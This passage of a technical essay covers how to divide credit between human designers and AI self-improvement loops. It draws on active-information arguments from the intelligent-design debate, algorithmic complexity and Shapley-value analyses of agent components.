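Critics have mostly accepted the mathematics and rejected the conclusion. Tellgren (2007) observed in *Comments on Dembski-Marks's "active information"* that the three kinds of "information" in an early draft are just probabilities on a logarithmic scale. This matters because "information" in its everyday sense suggests that somebody must have known something.

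Häggström (2005) explains in *Intelligent Design and the NFL Theorems* that averaging over all possible scoring functions amounts to giving every candidate an independent random score. Looking for the best candidate is then like looking for the ace of spades in a shuffled deck spread face down, where no order of turning over cards is better than any other. If biology worked this way, changing one letter of a person's DNA would be as bad as replacing all of it with random letters, and nobody would survive the mutations that everyone carries.

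Real fitness is clustered, meaning that similar DNA usually gives similar results. Dembski argued in his 2002 book that a designer must have arranged any such pattern. Häggström, criticising the book, answers that similar causes tend to have similar effects throughout nature and that ordinary science explains why. Felsenstein explains that most things interact only weakly, so moving a pebble in his back yard does not rearrange the trees and fences.

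Felsenstein and English (2015), in *Fitness surfaces and searches*, tried to show how little it takes to generate active information. They imagine an organism with 1,000 letters of DNA. In each generation it compares itself with all 3,000 sequences that differ from its own by one letter, and moves to the fittest. The target is the fittest sequence of all. One step reaches the target if the organism starts there or one letter away, which makes success 3,001 times as likely as with a single random draw. The step therefore generates 11.6 bits of active information without a designer.

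This part of their case is weaker than it looks, because the step tests 3,001 sequences and 3,001 random draws would do equally well. The same is true of a simulation by English in which fitness was completely random. The organism typically got stuck at a sequence fitter than 99.98% of all others, which is about as good as the best of 5,000 random draws.

If fitness is instead smooth, about 1.2 × 10<sup>107</sup> different starting sequences lead to the target within 49 steps in the most favourable case, a gain of about 356 bits over a single random draw. The organism makes 147,000 tests on the way, which account for 17 bits. The other 339 come from the smoothness, which, according to Felsenstein and English, requires only the laws of physics. They add that anyone who wants to credit a designer with those laws should argue with cosmologists. In a follow-up, *Why ID Advocates Downplay Our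 Disagreement With Them* (2015), they stress that they dispute only what the theorems imply.

Unlike biological evolution, a self-improvement loop has designers. So the critics' objections show only that the count can't measure how much of a loop's active information people contributed, not that they contributed nothing.

### Information that comes through the evaluator

A search can gain information that nobody typed in. Suppose a program has to find the square root of a twelve-digit number and is told that the root is a whole number below 1,048,576, or 2<sup>20</sup>. The evaluator squares each guess and reports whether the result is too high, too low or correct. By always guessing the middle of the remaining range, the program finds the root within 20 guesses. Twenty blind guesses would have about a 1 in 52,000 chance of finding it, so the search has 15.7 bits of active information.

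The person who wrote the evaluator didn't need to know the root, or even how to calculate one. The bits came from the evaluator's answers, and the answers followed from arithmetic. What an evaluator's answers say about its author depends on where they come from:

| Evaluator | What people put into it | Source of its information about the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Dawkins's program | The target phrase | The programmer |
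| Rewards for mathematical answers | An answer key | The people who solved the problems |
| EvoRank's hotel ranking | Records of past searches and bookings | The behaviour of travellers |
| Circle packing | A check for overlaps and a sum of radii | Geometry |

In the first two rows, people supplied the answer itself. In the last row they supplied only a definition of success, and the evaluator would work equally well if nobody had ever studied circle packing. Equal counts of active information in the first and last rows would therefore reflect very different contributions from the designers, though choosing a good evaluator can still be a major contribution.

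Devine (2018), in *An Algorithmic Information Theory Critique of Statistical Arguments for Intelligent Design*, builds on work by Wesley Elsberry and Jeffrey Shallit to argue that Dembski's earlier methods give no reliable way to work out the probabilities they need. He also argues that they compare the wrong things, because ruling out chance leaves both natural laws and design as possible explanations, and those two should be compared with each other. Similarly, showing that a loop beats blind sampling leaves its designers, language model, evaluator and earlier attempts as possible sources of the gain.

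### Montañez's theorem

*The Famine of Forte* (Montañez 2016) gives a more general version of the mathematics, without reference to biology. It fixes one search algorithm and considers every possible problem of a given difficulty. In each problem, k of the N candidates count as successes, so a blind attempt succeeds with probability p = k/N. The algorithm also has an "information resource", such as an evaluator or a set of training data, which may be helpful, useless or misleading. The algorithm can succeed with probability q or more per attempt on at most a fraction p/q of these problems. A gain of b bits makes success 2<sup>b</sup> times as likely as in a blind attempt, so the algorithm can gain b or more bits on at most a fraction 2<sup>−b</sup> of the problems.

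Suppose only one candidate is correct, and the algorithm and evaluator are both fixed. However many candidates there are, at most two of them could be the correct one and still be found with at least a 50% chance per attempt. An evaluator that reliably leads a loop to the right answer must therefore be closely matched to that answer.

Another of Montañez's theorems measures the match. It uses mutual information, the number of bits that knowing one thing reveals about another:

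q ≤ (mutual information + predictability + 1) / difficulty

The difficulty is −log<sub>2</sub>(p), and the predictability measures how much likelier some answers are than others before the search starts. The 1 in the bound allows for luck. If the difficulty is 20 bits, all answers are equally likely, and the evaluator carries 5 bits about the answer, the average chance of success per attempt is at most (5 + 0 + 1)/20, or 30%.

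This formula specifies how much information an evaluator must contain for a search to work, but it is the same whether that information comes from an expert, a dataset or a law of geometry. It also counts every conceivable problem equally. Montañez correctly notes that the favourable problems are few whatever the real world is like, but an algorithm can still do well on most of the problems people actually face if those problems fall mostly within that small group.

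### Estimating the bits from runs

In practice, someone has to estimate the formula's p and q. Díaz-Pachón and Hössjer (2022), in *Assessing, testing and estimating the amount of fine-tuning by means of active information*, use active information as a statistic to test the null hypothesis that a result came from a process with no knowledge of the problem. The more the observed success rate exceeds the rate expected under that hypothesis, the stronger the evidence against it. Díaz-Pachón and Hössjer also develop estimators for repeated independent runs of a search, and prove that the chance of a false alarm shrinks exponentially as the number of runs grows.

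They also model what lies between blindness and full knowledge. If P<sub>0</sub>(x) is the blind probability of candidate x and f(x) is its score, the informed search picks x with a probability proportional to

e<sup>θ f(x)</sup> × P<sub>0</sub>(x)

At θ = 0 the search ignores the scores, and as θ increases it concentrates on the highest-scoring candidates. With eight equally likely candidates, one of which scores 1 while the rest score 0, a θ of 1.95 multiplies the weight of the good candidate by about seven. This raises its probability from 1/8 to 1/2, a gain of 2 bits.

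Díaz-Pachón and Hössjer describe θ as the amount of background knowledge that someone puts into the search. But they also show that a step-by-step process can reach the same probabilities by proposing random changes, always accepting those that raise the score, and sometimes accepting those that lower it. They prove that the active information of this process grows with every step towards a limit. Nobody adds anything to the process after it starts, so the bits gained between steps 10 and 1,000 come from further use of the evaluator.

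The simplest estimate of q is the share of runs that succeed. If 10 of 20 runs succeed and p is known exactly, the standard error of the bit count is about 0.3 bits, which is good enough for most purposes. p is much harder to estimate. One can calculate it for a lock, but for programs that a language model writes, one has to draw samples. If p is 2<sup>−20</sup>, it takes about three million blind attempts to get three successes. After 300 blind attempts with no success, one can say with 95% confidence that p is below 1%, so a loop that succeeds half the time has at least 5.6 bits. Researchers will often have to settle for a lower limit like this.

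### How much selection can add

In loops that pick winners, part of the information comes from the picking. Choosing one of n candidates conveys at most log<sub>2</sub>(n) bits, because there are n possible outcomes. Active information has the same limit, because the winner can have a desired property only if at least one candidate has it, and with independent draws the chance of that is at most n times the chance for one. A loop that picks one of n candidates in each of r rounds can therefore gain at most r × log<sub>2</sub>(n) bits over a loop that picks at random. For example, twelve rounds of four candidates give at most 24 bits.

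Making ten new versions gains at most 3.32 bits, and often less. If each version has a 1% chance of being an improvement, the gain is 3.26 bits. If each has a 50% chance, the gain is only about one bit.

In the AIDE² run, the loop accepted seven of 99 rewrites. There are about 15 billion ways to choose seven rewrites from 99, so the accept-or-reject decisions carry about 34 bits, enough to specify about five characters of code. If the loop learned only these decisions from its evaluator, then nearly all of the final agent's code came from the starting program and the proposer. A few bits can still make a large difference if they separate a working agent from a broken one.

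Noise reduces the information further. Luo and colleagues found that a yes-or-no verdict on two similar agents was right 63% of the time when the agents were tested on separate random tasks, and 73% of the time when they were tested on the same well-chosen tasks. The verdict conveys 0.05 bits in the first case and 0.16 bits in the second.

Some loops also make poor use of the evaluator's verdicts. Dembski and Marks analyse a search for a string of 0s and 1s that starts with every digit wrong, flips a random digit at each step, and keeps the flip if it helps. For a string of 131 digits, this search needs about 715 tests, so it gains about 0.18 bits per test. A program that checked the digits in order would need only 131 tests with the same evaluator. The designers of both searches supplied the same information about the answer, but the second search is more than five times as fast.

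The limit on selection doesn't apply to loops where the proposer sees more than accept-or-reject decisions. In Yang and Shi's prompt-improvement experiments, the language model saw failed cases with the correct answers, and a single correct answer can contain more bits than dozens of such decisions.

### Counting what people wrote

Another approach measures the designers' input directly, by the length of its shortest description. It uses algorithmic complexity, which Devine defines as the length of the shortest program that produces a given string on a standard computer. A series of 200 coin tosses that all came up heads has a short description, because the program only has to store the number 200, which takes 8 bits, and an instruction to repeat. A typical random series of 200 tosses has no description much shorter than itself, so it takes about 200 bits.

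No procedure can find the shortest program for every string, but running the prompts, starting program and evaluator through a file compressor gives an upper limit on its length. Another option is to use the probability a language model gives each word of a prompt. The length in bits is then the sum of −log<sub>2</sub>(probability) over all the words, so surprising phrases add more bits than obvious ones.

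The bit count depends heavily on the method. A page of 2,000 letters and spaces contains about 9,500 bits if all 27 characters are equally likely, and about 8,100 if we account for the frequencies of English letters. It would contain 2,000 if a language model predicted the text well enough to need only one bit per character.

Both measures are also far larger than the 1.6 bits of active information for ShinkaEvolve's expert prompt, because most of the bits in a prompt determine its wording and have no effect on the answer. But a hint that is b bits long can't supply more than b bits of active information compared with a system that guesses its own hints. If a system succeeds with probability q when a person gives it the hint, then a system that made up a random hint of the same length would match the person's hint with probability 2<sup>−b</sup>, so it would succeed with probability at least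 2<sup>−b</sup> × q.

The argument also applies to a language model that writes its own hints. If the model would have produced the person's hint one time in eight, the hint supplies at most 3 bits. This is why extra context added almost nothing to AlphaEvolve's work on the Hausdorff–Young inequality, where the model could already produce the idea without it.

Description length can also give a percentage for texts that a person and a language model write together. Let x be what the person typed and y the finished text. Then

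human share = 1 − (bits needed for y, given x) / (bits needed for y alone)

If the model needs 1,000 bits to produce an essay with no input from the person and 400 bits given the person's notes, the human share is 60%. A person who pastes in a finished essay and asks for a spelling check gets close to 100%, which seems fair. But a person who pastes in 1,000 random letters and asks the model to repeat them also gets close to 100%, because the formula measures how much of the text the person determined, regardless of its quality.

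### What a closed program can produce

Algorithmic complexity seems to settle the question of credit in the designers' favour. Suppose a loop runs with no randomness and no input after it starts. The algorithmic complexity of its final output can't exceed that of its code by more than a small constant, because the code is a description of the output. If the loop produces a series of versions, specifying the millionth takes only about 20 more bits. In this sense, the designers supplied essentially all the information in anything such a loop produces.

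This limit hardly restricts loops built on a language model, because the model is part of the program. Even a small model with 7 billion 16-bit parameters takes up 112 billion bits, far more than any agent's code. Much of that information came from training data written by people who had nothing to do with the loop. The model also picks its words partly at random, and each random choice can add algorithmic information without improving the result.

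The bigger problem is that the limit can hold exactly and still be of little use for assigning credit. The rules of Go fit on a page, and a short program could play perfectly, given enough time, by trying every possible continuation to the end of the game. Perfect play therefore has very low algorithmic complexity, but no computer could finish the calculation. AlphaZero's playing strength contains little more algorithmic information than the rules, its training code and its random numbers. Yet neither the people who devised the rules thousands of years ago nor AlphaZero's programmers knew how to play as well as AlphaZero.

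The loop contributed computation, and algorithmic complexity ignores how long a program takes to run. Dembski and Marks argue that search algorithms don't create information, and they open their paper with the physicist Léon Brillouin's remark that a computing machine creates no new information but "performs a very valuable transformation of known information". The second half of that remark supports crediting the loop, because turning the rules of Go into a winning strategy is the part that people couldn't do.

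A similar exchange has followed Dembski's latest monograph. A forum thread, *Biocomplexity article by William Dembski scores 2*, describes a critic who insisted that an evolutionary algorithm only repeated what people had programmed into it, but who failed to find the solution the algorithm had found. He may have been right, in the algorithmic sense, that the program already contained the solution, but nobody could read it off the code.

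### Where the counts mislead

Every figure for active information depends on what counts as blind. Díaz-Pachón and Hössjer discuss several choices. The usual one gives all candidates the same probability, but this is impossible when the range of candidates has no limit. An alternative is to model how the system behaves without outside help and use that as the baseline. For a self-improvement loop, the choice can change the answer completely. Suppose that a loop finds a program 1,000 characters long half the time, and that only this exact program will do:

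| Baseline | Chance that the baseline succeeds | Active information of the loop |
|---|---|---|
| Random typing on a keyboard with 95 characters | 2<sup>−6,570</sup> | 6,569 bits |
| One sample from a language model | 2<sup>−10</sup> | 9 bits |
| Best of 1,024 samples from the same model | 63% | −0.3 bits |

All three figures describe the same loop. Compared with random typing, the loop appears to contain a huge amount of information, but nearly all of it is the language model's knowledge of how to write programs, so random typing is rarely an informative baseline. The loop does slightly worse than best-of-n with the same number of samples.

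Häggström shows that equal probabilities amount to a strong assumption, even though they can look like an admission of ignorance. He imagines someone who measures the fitness of 1,000 pairs of neighbouring DNA sequences and finds that the two sequences in each pair almost always have similar fitness. A sensible person would expect the same of other neighbours. Under the uniform model, the measurements would not change what to expect of other neighbours, because the model assumes that one sequence's fitness carries no information about any other's.

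The estimate also depends on how success is defined. ShinkaEvolve's expert prompt supplies an estimated 1.6 bits if success means matching the best known packing. If any valid packing counts, the prompt supplies zero bits, because both versions would presumably succeed every time. Researchers should define success before they see the results, since anyone who defines it afterward can choose the figure.

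Bits also don't measure the value of a contribution. Raising a success rate from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000 gains one bit, the same as raising it from 50% to 100%. The hint about Nikodym sets was a short formula, so it could have supplied only a modest number of bits compared with a system that guesses formulas, but it led AlphaEvolve to much smaller sets.

Adding intermediate steps to a search can even reduce the number of bits the guidance supplies. Dembski and Marks consider a search for a 36-character phrase that is guided through two easier phrases, each of which reveals something about the letters in the next. They calculate that this guidance supplies 29 bits. Leaving out the second easier phrase raises the figure to 50, because finding each intermediate phrase also takes searching.

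Some interactions disappear when gains are measured in bits instead of probability. Suppose one hint gives the first half of a 20-bit password and another gives the second half. Either hint alone raises the chance of a correct guess from about one in a million to about one in a thousand, while both together make it certain. Almost the whole gain in probability is therefore interaction, but in bits each hint contributes exactly 10 and the two add up to 20.

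This works because each hint multiplies the chance of success by a factor that doesn't depend on the other hints, which often isn't true of designer inputs and loops. If we treat the scores in the invented example of the engineer's advice and the overnight loop as success rates, the total gain is 1.32 bits, of which 0.42 come from the interaction between the two.

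## Can a joint gain be divided fairly with Shapley values?

An interaction, whether 15 points or 0.42 bits, can't be credited to any single contributor, so dividing it requires a rule. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley developed the best-known rule in the early 1950s for players who earn something together and have to share it.

Imagine that the contributors join one at a time, and that each gets credit for the rise in the score at the moment it joins. A contributor's Shapley value is the average of this credit over every possible order of joining. For the engineer's page of advice and the overnight loop, there are only two orders:

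| Order of joining | Credit to the advice | Credit to the loop |
|---|---|---|
| Advice first (score goes 20, 30, 50) | 10 | 20 |
| Loop first (score goes 20, 25, 50) | 25 | 5 |
| Average | 17.5 | 12.5 |

The advice gets 17.5 of the 30 points and the loop gets 12.5. With more contributors, it is easier to go through groups than orders. If there are n contributors, and v(S) is the score when only the group S takes part, then contributor i's share is

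φ<sub>i</sub> = Σ<sub>S</sub> [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every group S that doesn't include i, and |S| is the number of members in S. The first bracket is the fraction of all orders in which exactly the members of S join before i, and the second is what i adds to S.

Shapley proved that this is the only rule that meets four conditions:

- The shares sum to the total gain.
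- Two contributors that always have the same effect get equal shares.
- A contributor that never changes the score gets zero.
- If the score is the sum of the scores on several tests, each share is the sum of the shares on the separate tests.

The example shows why these conditions allow only one division. The gain of 30 points is the sum of three simpler gains: 10 points that appear whenever the advice is present, 5 that appear whenever the loop is present, and 15 that require both. The loop never affects the 10 points, so they all go to the advice, and the 5 points likewise go to the loop. The advice and the loop have the same effect on the 15 points, so each gets 7.5. The same reasoning applies to any number of contributors, with each interaction split equally among the contributors it requires.

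The condition about adding up tests is the easiest to doubt. It is convenient for anyone who averages several benchmarks, but it isn't obvious that fairness requires it. Economists who study joint profits also consider a proportional rule, which meets the other three conditions. It divides the surplus in proportion to what each party can earn alone. The advice alone is worth twice as much as the loop alone, so it would get 10 of the 15 extra points, and the final shares would be 20 and 10. This rule gives no answer when neither party can earn anything alone, as in Lenat's account of Eurisko.

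### Counting the contributors differently

Suppose the engineer's advice consists of two parts, a list of tools and an explanation of how to use them, and neither is any use without the other. The scores stay exactly as they were. But there are now three contributors and six orders of joining. The loop adds 20 points only when it joins last, which happens in two of the six orders, and 5 points otherwise:

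(4 × 5 + 2 × 20) / 6 = 10

Splitting the advice in two has lowered the loop's share from 12.5 to 10 points, although nothing else has changed. If the advice had m parts, each useless without the others, the loop's share would be 5 + 15/(m + 1), or 6.5 points for nine parts. Splitting the loop instead would raise its total share.

| How the contributors are counted | People's share | Loop's share |
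|---|---|---|
| One page of advice, one loop | 17.5 | 12.5 |
| Advice in two parts, one loop | 20 | 10 |
| One page of advice, loop in two parts | 15 | 15 |
| One page of advice, a human-written evaluator, one loop | 22.5 | 7.5 |

The last row assumes that the loop gains nothing without an evaluator to pick its winners. Every version of the example included the evaluator, but the earlier ones treated it as a fixed condition and gave it no credit.

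Eurisko's tournament win shows how much the Shapley split can depend on how we count contributions. If Lenat and the program were both indispensable, each gets half the credit. If we count Lenat's typed-in concepts, his starting fleet and his morning culling separately, and assume that each was indispensable, he gets three quarters. His own figure of 60% falls in between.

One repair is to put contributors into groups and allow only the orders that keep each group together, which gives the Owen value. With both parts of the advice in one group, the loop gets 12.5 points again, however finely someone divides the page. But the loop's share still depends on how the evaluator is grouped, and it falls to 10 points if the evaluator joins the advice in the people's group.

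### Lewontin's objection

Geneticists had a similar dispute about how much of a trait to credit to genes and how much to the environment. Lewontin (1974), in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, argued that the question has no answer when causes interact. If two men each lay bricks for a wall, we can count each man's bricks, but if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, we can't tell who did more by comparing the volumes of mortar and bricks. The question does have an answer when the causes simply add up. In the example, the interaction would then be zero, and every method in this dispute would give the same shares.

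Statisticians often avoid the problem by dividing up the variation in a population instead of a single outcome. Lewontin showed that the answer then depends on which cases the population contains. Likewise, the loop would seem to add about 20 points in a collection of agents where nearly all have the engineer's advice, but about 5 where hardly any do.

Lewontin disputed the claim that a highly heritable trait must be hard to change. He pointed out that a trait can be completely heritable in one population and still respond to a simple change in the environment. A share of credit is just as poor a guide to what will happen if someone doubles the length of a loop or hires a second engineer. Lewontin wanted researchers to report the trait that each genotype produces in each environment. In the example, the equivalent is to report the table of four scores.

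The philosopher Robert Northcott thinks Lewontin's conclusion about single outcomes is too strong. *Can ANOVA Measure Causal Strength?* (Northcott 2008) defines the strength of a cause as the outcome with that cause minus the outcome with a stated alternative, with everything else held constant. This definition lets us assign credit even when causes interact, but there is "no single canonical apportionment", because each alternative gives a different figure. In Northcott's invented example, a farmer can afford one of two upgrades. Better fertiliser would add 7.5 units of plant height, and better plants would add 2.5. With two different upgrades on offer, fertiliser would add 3 and plants would add 5, so neither cause is more important in general.

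Defenders of Shapley values can accept all this. Two people sharing a taxi can agree to split the fare for the shared part of the journey equally without believing that each caused half of it. The Shapley value is a similar convention. It suits dividing prize money, or comparing research groups that use the same rule and the same list of contributors. It is less suitable as a measurement. In the example, no experiment will show the loop adding 12.5 points, its Shapley value, because it adds 5 without the advice and 20 with it. Rahwan and Michalak (2013), who proposed Shapley values for judging groups of algorithms, wrote that they provide "the correct answer", but that is true only if one already accepts the four conditions.

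### Every combination of five components

*More Is Not Always Better* (Liu, 2026) contains the largest exact calculation for a language-model agent. Liu tested every combination of five components that developers often add to agents: planning instructions, tools, a working memory, a format for step-by-step reasoning, and a prompt to reflect after each step. Each component is a block of text that can be included in the agent's instructions or left out, so there are 2<sup>5</sup> = 32 combinations. Liu ran each one with Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, on 100 questions from each of two benchmarks. HotpotQA asks questions that require several facts, and its score, from 0 to 1, measures how closely an answer's words match the correct answer. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems.

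| Component | Shapley value, HotpotQA | Shapley value, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | +0.177 | +0.194 |
| Step-by-step format | +0.028 | +0.023 |
| Reflection | +0.004 | +0.065 |
| Memory | −0.016 | +0.015 |
| Planning | −0.029 | −0.057 |
| Sum | 0.164 | 0.240 |

On HotpotQA, the agent scored 0.047 with none of the components and 0.210 with all five. The Shapley values sum to this gain of 0.163, apart from rounding. Planning gets a negative share because it lowered the score in 15 of the 16 pairs of agents that differ only in planning.

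The step-by-step format is harder to summarise with a single Shapley value because its effect depended on what else the agent had. Adding it to an agent with only tools lowered the score by 0.068, but adding it to one with tools, planning and reflection raised the score by 0.094. Its value of +0.028 could therefore be mistaken for a small, harmless benefit.

On GSM8K, an agent with three components (tools, the step-by-step format and reflection) scored 0.43, while the full agent with all five scored 0.24. Planning caused most of the drop. Removing it from the full agent raised the score by 0.18, to 0.42, but its Shapley value is only −0.057 because that value also averages in planning's effect on agents that scored badly anyway. A developer deciding whether to remove planning needs the 0.18 figure. Luck probably inflated the 0.43 a little, since it was the best of 32 scores, though the runner-up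 also reached 0.42.

The tools' large share partly reflects access to the command for submitting an answer, as Liu acknowledges. The block of text that describes the tools also contains this command, so the 16 agents without that block could hardly complete a task. The GSM8K values sum to the full agent's score, so the agent without components scored about zero, even though a model like Llama-3.1-8B can solve many of these problems when asked directly. A Shapley calculation needs a score for every combination of components, including combinations that can't really run, and their scores affect the shares.

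Random variation also affects these figures. Over ten random seeds, a given agent's HotpotQA score varied by about 0.04. The Shapley values come from one seed, and if the errors are independent, each HotpotQA value has a standard error of about 0.02. A single comparison with and without a component would have a standard error of nearly 0.06, but the Shapley value averages 16 comparisons. Even so, only the tools' value on HotpotQA clearly differs from zero by this standard. Liu's own 95% interval for planning on that benchmark, −0.055 to −0.003, also narrowly excludes zero.

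### Publishing the whole table

Liu's experiment is a full factorial design, which means running every combination of the factors under study. Statisticians usually summarise such a design with main effects and interactions. A factor's main effect is the average difference it makes across all combinations of the others. With two factors this equals the Shapley value, so the summary for the advice and the loop would be

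- advice 17.5, loop 12.5, interaction 15.

The interaction shows that the first two figures are averages of very different effects. With three or more factors, main effects and Shapley values differ, because the Shapley value gives more weight to the smallest and largest groups. In the version with two-part advice, the loop's main effect is 8.75 and its Shapley value is 10. Main effects also don't generally sum to the total gain.

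An exact Shapley calculation uses the same runs needed to calculate the interactions, so the interactions can always be published too. Readers can then use the full table of results to calculate shares by whatever rule they prefer.

A model that adds up one fixed amount per component explains 92% of the variation in Liu's HotpotQA scores. Adding terms for every pair of components made it worse at predicting scores that it had not seen. Liu concludes that the components mostly act independently. However, the 32 published scores show that the presence of tools alone explains 86% of the variation, so this is mainly one large effect with small ones around it. Some dependence remains. The tools, the step-by-step format and reflection have a three-way interaction of

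0.271 − (0.217 + 0.212 + 0.054) + (0.284 + 0.099 + 0.050) − 0.047 ≈ 0.17

where the first number is the score with all three, the brackets contain the scores with two and with one, and the last is the score with none. The 95% interval runs from about 0 to 0.35, so the interaction could be tiny or as large as the tools' own share.

With five factors, running a well-chosen half of the 32 combinations is enough to estimate every main effect and two-way interaction, provided that interactions among three or more factors are negligible. That assumption is risky if three components can interact as strongly as these may.

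The scores in the table also apply to only one language model. Adding reflection to an agent with tools lowered the HotpotQA score by 0.072 with the 8-billion-parameter Llama and raised it by 0.072 with the 70-billion-parameter version. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the agents Liu tested all scored between 0.395 and 0.398, so there was almost no gain to divide.

### What stands in for an absent part

Liu could delete a component, but some parts of an agent have to be replaced instead. In *Who's the MVP?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied agents with four modules, for planning, reasoning, acting and reflecting, each of which needs a language model. Every module used Llama-3-8B by default. They then swapped a stronger model into every combination of modules, from none to all four, which takes 16 versions. They tested nine models this way on CapaBench, a collection of more than 1,500 tasks.

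The shares add up to the difference in success rate between an agent that uses the default model throughout and one that uses the other model throughout. Replacing Llama with Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised the success rate on computer theorem-proving tasks by 79.8 points, and the acting module's share was 66.0. On command-line tasks, the gain was 59.8 points and the reasoning module's share was 45.8.

Yang and colleagues then repeated the tests on robot tasks with GPT-3.5-turbo as the default. The shares changed, so they checked whether the models still ranked in the same order for each module. For the reasoning module, 92% of pairs of models kept their order, but for reflection only 58% did, close to the 50% expected by chance. Reflection contributed almost nothing in most tests, so small changes could reorder the models.

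They also used the values to choose a team, giving each module to the model with the highest value for it. The mixed team beat every single model in four of seven kinds of task and tied the best one in two. In mathematics it scored 83.8%, while Qwen2.5-32B alone scored 86.6%. The values came from agents that mixed each model with Llama, never with its teammates in the final team, so they might not reflect interactions between the strong models.

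The choice of substitute also matters for text. *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (Zhang, Xu and Chen, 2026) compared prewritten plans for customer-service tasks with shuffled words from the company's policy, matched in length. The success rate was 7.2 points higher with the plans than with the shuffled words. It was 1.9 points higher with the shuffled words than with no guidance, though this difference could easily be chance. The plans' contribution would therefore be about 7 points if the substitute is shuffled words and perhaps 9 if it is empty space. The substitute for an engineer's advice could be an empty page, generic advice, or advice the model wrote for itself, and an input ablation requires the same choice.

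### Estimating shares from a sample

The number of combinations doubles with each new contributor, so researchers often test only a sample of them. *AgentSHAP* (Horovicz, 2025) estimates how much each of an agent's tools contributed to an answer. It tests the agent with each tool removed in turn, then with a random half of the remaining combinations, so an agent with eight tools needs about 130 runs instead of 256.

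Horovicz repeated the calculation three times and got very similar shares (0.945 on a scale where 1 means the same proportions). But the test used only three tools, which have eight combinations, so it is weak evidence about sampling error with larger sets. Testing half of all combinations also soon becomes impractical as tools are added, since 20 tools have over a million combinations.

Sampling random orders of joining scales better than computing Shapley values exactly. With n contributors, each order takes about n runs and gives one estimate of every contributor's effect. In the example, the loop's effect is 5 or 20 points depending on the order, so the average over 100 random orders would usually be within 1.5 points of the exact value, 12.5. With ten contributors, 100 orders take about 1,000 runs, barely fewer than the 1,024 needed for the exact answer. With 20, they take about 2,000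 runs instead of about a million.

Another problem is that AgentSHAP (Horovicz) scores each combination of tools by how similar the resulting answer is to the one the agent gives with all its tools, without checking whether that answer is right. A broken calculator that leads the agent to a wrong answer would get a large share, so the shares are best read as influence over the answer.

Despite these problems, Shapley values can be more informative than removing one part at a time. *SkillShapley* (2026) tested this on written instructions for agents by ranking the blocks of text by importance with different methods, then deleting the top-ranked blocks. On all three tasks where exact Shapley values could be calculated, performance fell fastest when they were used for the ranking. Removing one block at a time misses the importance of blocks that can replace each other, because an agent that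 has lost one can still use the other.

### Contributors that arrive at different times

Researchers used Shapley values to compare algorithms before applying them to agents. Much of this work concerns SAT solvers, programs that determine whether a logical formula can be true. Different solvers do well on different formulas, so it helps to keep a portfolio of them and run the best one for each problem. *Using the Shapley Value to Analyze Algorithm Portfolios* (Fréchette, Kotthoff and colleagues, 2016) applies Shapley values to the solvers in SAT competitions.

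Suppose two nearly identical solvers each solve the same 100 problems. Removing either one loses nothing, so both appear worthless, but if they are judged separately, each gets credit for all 100. Their Shapley values are 50 each.

The measures can disagree sharply on real problems too. *A case study of algorithm selection for the traveling thief problem* (2016) compares algorithms on 9,720 versions of a puzzle in which a thief chooses both a route and what to steal. S5 had the best results by itself and the highest Shapley value, but ranked only third by how much the portfolio would lose without it. CS2SA had the worst results by itself and the lowest Shapley value, but ranked first by that measure because it did something the other algorithms couldn't.

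Splitting credit equally between two similar solvers seems unfair if one is a copy of the other. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) describes a variant from the 2018 paper *Quantifying Algorithmic Improvements over Time*, called the temporal Shapley value, that accounts for when each solver appeared. This value leaves out any order in which a newer solver joins before an older one, so the copy gets credit only for problems that no earlier solver could solve.

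This rule protects an inventor from imitators, but it favours the loop when applied to self-improvement. People normally supply the starting program, the evaluator and the advice before the loop begins, so the advice joins first. The advice gets 10 points and the loop gets 20, which includes the whole gain from their interaction.

Shapley values are also harder to apply to a whole field's progress over time. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) attributes 60–95% of recent performance gains to more computing power and 5–40% to better algorithms. For image recognition, *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) attributes 25–70% of gains to algorithms in most cases. But *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) presents evidence that some of the most important algorithmic advances improve performance mainly at large scale. If so, much of the progress comes from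 the interaction between computing power and algorithms, and the percentages depend on the convention used to divide it.

### People and the loop as the contributors

No published study appears to treat people's inputs and a self-improvement loop as the contributors in a Shapley calculation. The closest studies divide credit within the AI system. In *Extending Reasoning in Typed Decision Models via Looping* (2026), the contributors are groups of tokens that a model updates on repeated passes. *Recursive Collective Intelligence* (2026) describes a group of agents that trains on its own results and rewards each member according to its Shapley value.

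Yang and Shi's test on Banking77 has the numbers needed to calculate Shapley values, because they ran the loop with and without their added sentence, and with and without building on earlier prompts. Together, the two changes raised accuracy from 0.225 to 0.856.

| Rule | Share of the added sentence | Share of building on earlier prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Credit the sentence first | 0.092 | 0.539 |
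| Credit the building first | 0.484 | 0.147 |
| Shapley value | 0.288 | 0.343 |

Yang and Shi wrote the sentence after reading the loop's logs, so the temporal rule would credit the building first and give the sentence about three quarters of the gain. The Shapley value gives it less than half. Neither figure covers people's other contributions, such as the task, the evaluator and the rest of the instructions.

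Before the first run of a full study, researchers would need a list of contributors, a reason for dividing them up that way, and a substitute for each designer input. They would also have to decide what removing the loop means. If it means leaving the starting program unchanged, the loop gets credit for everything that repeated attempts achieve, but if it means using best-of-n with the same proposer and budget, the loop gets credit only for building on earlier attempts. Some runs could use a weaker evaluator, but every run would need one, and a separate test would have to grade every combination.

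*A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) adds that a fair comparison of two improvers needs the same starting states, access to resources and evaluation conditions. It also counts the resources used to discover and check a new method toward the improvement budget. For designer inputs, this would include the hours engineers spent writing and testing the advice, which papers rarely report.

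For n contributors, the number of runs is 2<sup>n</sup> times the number of repeats, which the table assumes is five. The lower price is the budget per problem in Gideoni and colleagues' tests of code evolution, and the higher is the estimated cost of a full run of the Darwin Gödel Machine.

| Contributors | Combinations | Runs | Cost at $20 per run | Cost at $22,000 per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
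| 2 | 4 | 20 | $400 | $440,000 |
| 3 | 8 | 40 | $800 | $880,000 |
| 5 | 32 | 160 | $3,200 | $3.5 million |
| 8 | 256 | 1,280 | $25,600 | $28 million |

A Shapley study with five contributors is affordable today for small mathematical problems, but even two contributors would be expensive for agents that rewrite their own code. Existing ablations test too few combinations to compute Shapley values. AlphaEvolve's full system and the five versions with one component removed make up only six of the 32 combinations.

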